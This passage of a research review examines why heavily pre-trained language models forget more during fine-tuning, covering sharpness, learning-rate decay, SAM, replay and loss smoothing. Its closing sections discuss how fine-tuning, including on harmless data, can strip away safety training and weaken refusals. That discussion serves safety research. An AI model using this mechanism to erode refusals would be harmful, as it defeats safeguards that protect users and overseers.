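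Rofin and colleagues then fine-tuned the checkpoints for 500 steps at fixed learning rates and recorded the drop in accuracy on six general tests. In SmolLM3, forgetting increased suddenly when the decay began. This supports their argument better than the rise in sharpness does, because their measure of sharpness is itself a noise test, so the rise alone would largely restate the finding that some checkpoints are more sensitive to noise than others.

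They also propose that sharpness leads to forgetting through feature drift, the change in a model's internal representations of text. They measured drift as the angle between the main directions of variation in those representations before and after fine-tuning. For each of the first 100 fine-tuning steps, drift grew roughly in proportion to the step size, but each increase in step size reduced the loss by less than the one before. Large steps therefore cause more drift for the same amount of learning.

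The parabola shows why a sharper model has the same problem. For a step with learning rate η in a valley of curvature h, the distance moved per unit of improvement is proportional to 1/(1 − ηh/2). When ηh is 0.5, the weights move 1.33 times as far for the same improvement as they would with very small steps. When ηh is 1 they move twice as far, and when it is 1.5, four times. Only the product ηh matters, so doubling the curvature has the same effect as doubling the learning rate. This fits the comparison between checkpoints, where later, sharper checkpoints drifted more for a given step size. Because h is the curvature of the fine-tuning loss, the account assumes that a model with a sharp pre-training loss also starts fine-tuning in a sharp region.

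The linear theory of 2025 can't explain this effect, because in it each learned feature ends up at a point set by the two tasks and λ, whatever the learning rate. Rofin and colleagues used a different toy network, with 100 features and fewer fine-tuning examples than features, so many solutions fitted the data. Training with small steps kept most of the features from pre-training, while training with large steps lost many of the features the new task didn't need. This setup is closer to fine-tuning a language model on a small dataset than the linear theory is.

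### Is it the decay or the tokens?

Rofin and colleagues say their evidence shows only a correlation between decay and sharpness, not that one causes the other. Developers sometimes switch to different training text near the end of pre-training, as OLMo-2's did for the last stage of its decay, so the timing of a jump alone doesn't show what caused it.

Only one experiment isolated the effect of learning-rate decay on sharpness, and it did not find that decay increased it. The researchers started from a SmolLM3 checkpoint in the constant phase and continued pre-training for 2,000 steps. One run kept the learning rate constant, and the other lowered it to zero over the last 1,000 steps. Sharpness was similar in both runs and, if anything, fell slightly. The researchers suspect that the test was too short or that a switch to different training text disturbed it, and either is plausible.

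Watts and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon provide better causal evidence. They pre-trained 60-million-parameter models on the same 192 billion tokens and changed only the share of the run spent lowering the learning rate. The models with longer decays forgot more for the same amount of learning, so decay itself seems to contribute to forgetting. In an earlier workshop version, they blamed the increase in brittleness on the decay period alone.

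But a low final learning rate can't be the whole explanation. In the small-model experiments, sensitivity rose with the token budget even though Springer and colleagues lowered the rate to zero in every run.

The decay explanation is still consistent with this result if the time spent at low learning rates matters as well as the final rate. In these runs, the rate is below a tenth of its peak for a little under a fifth of training, which is about 0.7 billion tokens in the shortest run and 24 billion in the longest. A low rate lets a model enter steeper regions, but getting there takes time, and the longest run spent 32 times as long at low rates as the shortest.

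On this reading, token count and decay are compatible explanations. Pre-training at a high, constant learning rate might continue for a long time without making a model more fragile, while each further token at a low rate would add to the damage. That fits both the flat stretch in SmolLM3 and the steady rise in the small models, although nobody has tested it directly. Watts and colleagues varied the token budget under a schedule like SmolLM3's, but they gave the last 10% of every run to decay, so the decay grew from 1.2 billion tokens in the shortest run to 19.2 billion in the longest. A cleaner test would fix the number of decay tokens and lengthen only the constant phase.

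## What reduces the damage, and what does it mean for safety training?

If sharpness makes a base model fragile, developers can try to pre-train flatter models. Watts and colleagues tried SAM, higher peak learning rates and shorter decay periods on models with 20, 60 and 150 million parameters. They did over 80 pre-training runs and about 3,500 fine-tuning runs on code, maths, instructions and text about music. A model that learns little from fine-tuning also forgets little, so they fine-tuned each base model at many learning rates and compared runs that reached the same loss on the new data.

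### Pre-training a flatter model

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which computes each update at a nearby point where the loss is higher, reduced forgetting. The researchers pre-trained 60-million-parameter models on 192 billion tokens and fine-tuned them on StarCoder, a collection of computer code. Fine-tuning raised loss on web text by about 0.5 in the ordinary model and 0.1 in the SAM model, an 80% reduction. The benefit was smallest for Tülu 3, an instruction dataset, probably because its text is closer to the pre-training data.

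SAM's advantage also grew as the token budget rose from 12 billion to 192 billion tokens. Watts and colleagues compared base models with the same pre-training loss, to rule out the possibility that SAM simply learns more slowly and so produces a model like an ordinary one stopped earlier, before it became fragile. On three of the five datasets, the ordinary models reached a point where further improvement in the base model made the fine-tuned model worse. The SAM models kept improving up to the largest budget tested. SAM therefore delays catastrophic overtraining in these small models, though the problem may still appear at larger budgets.

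The learning-rate changes need no extra computation. The base model performed best with a moderate peak rate and a decay lasting 20% of the run. But the trade-off between learning and forgetting during fine-tuning kept improving up to the highest peak rate tried, which was ten times the best rate for the base model. It was also best with the shortest decay tried, 5% of the run. Developers who tune these settings by the base model's loss, as most do, will choose a worse starting point for fine-tuning.

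The researchers could keep much of SAM's benefit by using it only for the decay, the last 10% of training. This adds about 10% to the compute, whereas using SAM for the whole run doubles it. The saving made a larger test practical. They took OLMo-2-1B after 4 trillion tokens and trained two copies on another 50 billion, one with the standard optimizer and one with SAM. Before fine-tuning, the standard copy averaged 43.2 on ten general tests and the SAM copy 42.9. After fine-tuning, the SAM copy had forgotten 31% less with MetaMath and 22% less with StackMathQA, both sets of maths problems, and 35% less with Tülu 3.

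The paper contradicts itself about the fourth dataset, MusicPile. According to its results section, SAM made the model more robust on all four datasets, but according to its conclusion, SAM did not reduce forgetting on MusicPile. The appendix has a graph for this dataset but no percentage. It is safer to assume that SAM succeeded on only three of the four. A failure on MusicPile would be odd, because it was among the datasets where SAM helped the small models most.

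Compressing the weights to 4 bits lowered the ordinary copy's average to 38.9 and the SAM copy's to 40.6. Measured from 43.2, the SAM copy lost 40% less, but most of the difference comes from GSM8K, a test of school maths problems, where the ordinary copy fell from 44.0 to 21.6 and the SAM copy from 42.5 to 35.2. Without GSM8K, the SAM copy's loss is about 17% smaller than the ordinary copy's. SAM seems to have protected the model's fragile maths skill very well and its other skills modestly.

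The experiment shows that a short intervention at the end of a very long training run can make the resulting model less fragile. Both copies were trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment can't show whether SAM moves the inflection point in a model of this size.

### Leaving out the decay

Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, went further and kept the learning rate constant to the end. They pre-trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned them on Tülu 3 at many different learning rates, and compared them with models pre-trained under several decay schedules. Some runs included mid-training, which is a shorter stage on selected high-quality text before fine-tuning. The table gives the constant-rate model's average score, in points, relative to the best decay schedule at each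 stage.

| Model and training | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| 8B | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| 1B with mid-training | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| 8B with mid-training | −2.1 | +1.1 |
| 1B, 2 trillion tokens | −1.5 | +0.7 |
| 1B, 2 trillion tokens plus 500 billion of mid-training | −0.3 | +1.4 |

The constant-rate model scores lower before fine-tuning and higher afterward in every comparison. The gains are small, and the first is well within the 0.9-point spread among the decay schedules, but six results in the same direction are hard to attribute to chance. They also extend the pattern to models with 8 billion parameters, where direct evidence of catastrophic overtraining is lacking.

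Yano and colleagues also found that sharpness was two to three times higher in the 1-billion-parameter models whose learning rate had decayed. Because these models differed only in their learning-rate schedule, this is stronger evidence for the decay explanation than the rise in sharpness that Rofin and colleagues observed during decay in public checkpoints. The study shows that decay makes models perform worse after fine-tuning, but it did not compare token budgets, so it leaves open whether a constant-rate model would eventually get worse with more text.

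### Changing the fine-tuning

Most people who fine-tune a model did not pre-train it, so they have to work with the weights they are given. Their simplest option is to lower the learning rate. This reduced forgetting in the experiments by Rofin and colleagues, who let each run continue until it overfitted. But training at a lower rate takes more steps to reach a given loss, and a developer with a fixed number of steps may end up with a model that hasn't learned the task. Even at the lower rates, every model lost some of its general ability during fine-tuning.

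Another option is replay, which mixes ordinary pre-training text into the fine-tuning data. Developers usually do this to protect old abilities and expect it to reduce performance on the new task. But Kotha and Liang found in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) that replay can improve performance on the new task too. In models with 150 million parameters and only 4 million tokens of target data, the best mixture helped as much as increasing the target data by a factor of up to 1.87, though the factor was only 1.09 for code. With Llama 3 models of 8 billion parameters, replay raised success at web navigation by up to 4.5% and accuracy on questions in Basque by 2%, even though the researchers used substitutes for Meta's unreleased training text.

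Replay takes more computation, because a run that spends half its fine-tuning steps on old text needs twice as many steps to cover the same new data. Kotha and Liang also ask developers to release checkpoints from before the learning-rate decay, which they expect to be better starting points. Their experiments do not vary the length of pre-training, so they cannot show whether replay removes the damage from overtraining.

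A group in Montreal tested exactly that. Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, argue that some of the damage comes from switching abruptly from one kind of data to another. Their method changes the training loss gradually:

L = (1 − α)L_pre + αL_new

L_pre is the loss on pre-training text, L_new is the loss on the fine-tuning data, and α rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a set number of steps. After that, fine-tuning continues as usual.

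They repeated the OLMo-1B experiment with seven checkpoints, from 1.38 to 3.09 trillion tokens. Two of these, at 2.52 and 2.73 trillion, fall in the gap that Jacob Springer and his coauthors left untested around the supposed turning point. They fine-tuned each checkpoint on Anthropic-HH and TULU in three ways: normally, with loss smoothing, and with a constant half-and-half replay mixture. With normal fine-tuning, performance again declined as pre-training continued. An independent group has now reproduced the central result, but the checkpoints came from the same pre-training run, so the learning-rate confound remains.

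With smoothing, performance held steady or rose as the token budget grew, and the last checkpoint produced the best TULU result. The weights were identical in all three conditions, so the fragility reported in the 2025 paper had not destroyed the last checkpoint's advantage. The checkpoint showed worse results only when the researchers fine-tuned it in the ordinary way.

The benefit may not come from the gradual change, because constant replay also reduced the decline. On Anthropic-HH, the longest smoothing period lasted 128 of the 141 steps, so it was very similar to replay. In a separate test on an image classifier, smoothing and full-length replay both kept accuracy on the original task at about 84%, compared with 14% for normal fine-tuning. Smoothing was 0.2 points better than replay on the new task. For now, the practical advice is to include some pre-training text, and the exact schedule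 seems to matter less.

### Does safety training cost an overtrained model more?

Safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests among other things, also changes the weights after pre-training. The headline result of the 2025 paper comes from a dataset associated with safety, Anthropic-HH (HH stands for "helpful and harmless"), but the researchers used it for ordinary instruction tuning. Neither they nor Patil and colleagues measured refusals or harmlessness.

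One safety worry that could follow from the work is that safety training makes an overtrained model lose more of its general ability than a model with less pretraining. This is close to what the experiments measured, and it is plausible wherever safety training works like the fine-tuning in those experiments. But companies also use reinforcement learning, often with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. In the linear theory, a penalty of that kind delays the decline. Watts and colleagues list reinforcement learning and preference training among the methods they did not study.

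The known remedies are also well suited to this worry, because they protect abilities learned in pre-training. When OpenAI made InstructGPT in 2022, it was already mixing pre-training text into this kind of training to limit the loss of ability.

### Does later fine-tuning erase safety training more easily?

Progressive sensitivity concerns what a model learned in pre-training, and models mostly learn to refuse requests later. So the other worry, that a user who fine-tunes an overtrained model will undo its safety training more easily, does not follow from it. A model's knowledge of history could become more fragile without its refusals becoming more fragile, or the reverse.

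Fine-tuning on harmless data can certainly weaken refusals. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, offer an explanation based on curvature. (The first author is Max Springer of Princeton, not Jacob Springer.) Their starting point resembles the formula for forgetting:

safety loss ≈ ½ΔᵀFΔ

Δ is again the change in the weights. F, the Fisher information matrix, measures how strongly small changes in the weights alter the probabilities of safe replies. The researchers found that a few directions account for most of this sensitivity. Because there are so few, fine-tuning on an unrelated task may mostly miss them at first. But the gradient changes direction as the weights move, so the path can bend towards a sensitive direction even if it started at right angles to one.

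After a short time t, the bend moves the weights by about ½γt² in the sensitive directions, where γ is the strength of the bend. If the curvature in those directions is at least λ, the safety loss is at least about λγ²t⁴/8. Doubling the fine-tuning time would multiply this bound by 16, which could make a gradual process look like a sudden collapse.

The proof assumes the bend exists, but the researchers could not measure it directly because doing so takes too much computation. They tested a simpler prediction, that fine-tuning does more harm when the weights move further in the sensitive directions. They fine-tuned two models, with 1.7 and 3 billion parameters, on seven datasets and had another model rate their replies to 520 harmful requests. Every dataset made the models more harmful. When they updated all the weights, the overlap between the weight changes and the sensitive directions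 separated most of the dangerous datasets from the benign ones, but missed one dangerous dataset. The measure did not work for LoRA, a popular method that trains a small add-on to the weights.

This is a possible mechanism for the second worry. If longer pre-training raised λ, the same fine-tuning would remove more of the safety training. Max Springer and colleagues did not vary the length of pre-training, so their results can't show whether this happens.

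### The elasticity experiment

In *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024), Ji, Wang and colleagues at Peking University compare safety training across pre-training checkpoints. They argue that models are elastic, meaning that further training tends to return them to the behaviour they learned in pre-training. They trained checkpoints of TinyLlama, a small open model, taken after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens, on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe replies and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones, and scored the safety of each model's answers. With longer pre-training, safety fell faster at first and more slowly afterwards. The same thing happened when they taught the models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones.

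Their explanation treats a model as a compressed version of all its training data. When new data arrives, the model's fit to each older dataset worsens, and it worsens faster for smaller datasets. If the pre-training text is 10,000 times larger than the safety data, the fit to the safety data should worsen roughly 10,000 times faster than the fit to the pre-training text. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker one stretches more. However, the theorem describes a model trained on all the datasets together, whereas developers train on one after another.

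This seems to conflict with progressive sensitivity. According to the spring theory, more pre-training data makes pre-trained behaviour harder to change, but in Springer and his coauthors' experiments it made pre-trained abilities easier to damage. The two sets of experiments are compatible, because Ji and colleagues measured how quickly safe behaviour disappeared, not the damage to general ability. If every update has a larger effect on a heavily pre-trained model, it could lose both its safety training and its general ability faster.

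That reading would explain the TinyLlama result without elasticity. The second round of training taught the model unsafe replies directly, so a steep fall that levels off might only mean that the model learned them quickly. Fine-tuning on something unrelated, such as maths, would be a better test. An elastic model should drift back towards its pre-trained behaviour and keep its general ability, while a sensitive one should lose both.

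Another result suggests that elasticity and overtraining are different things. Ji and colleagues compared Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters and found that safety also fell faster in the larger ones. In the overtraining experiments, the larger OLMo model showed no decline, unlike the smaller one.

The TinyLlama experiment is the best available evidence for the second worry, but it covers only three checkpoints of one small model, and those checkpoints may also differ in learning rate. A stronger test would take models pretrained on different numbers of tokens, give them the same decay and safety training, fine-tune them on harmless data, and count refusals. It could also use the method in *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), which sets out to measure curvature separately for refusals and for general knowledge, before and after harmless fine-tuning. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*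 (2026) is not a substitute for this test, because it uses "overtrained" to mean too much fine-tuning.

Developers also can't assume that the remedies for overtraining will protect refusals. Replaying web text helps preserve what a model learned in pre-training, but most web text contains no refusals. Someone fine-tuning a finished assistant would probably need to replay examples from its safety training as well.
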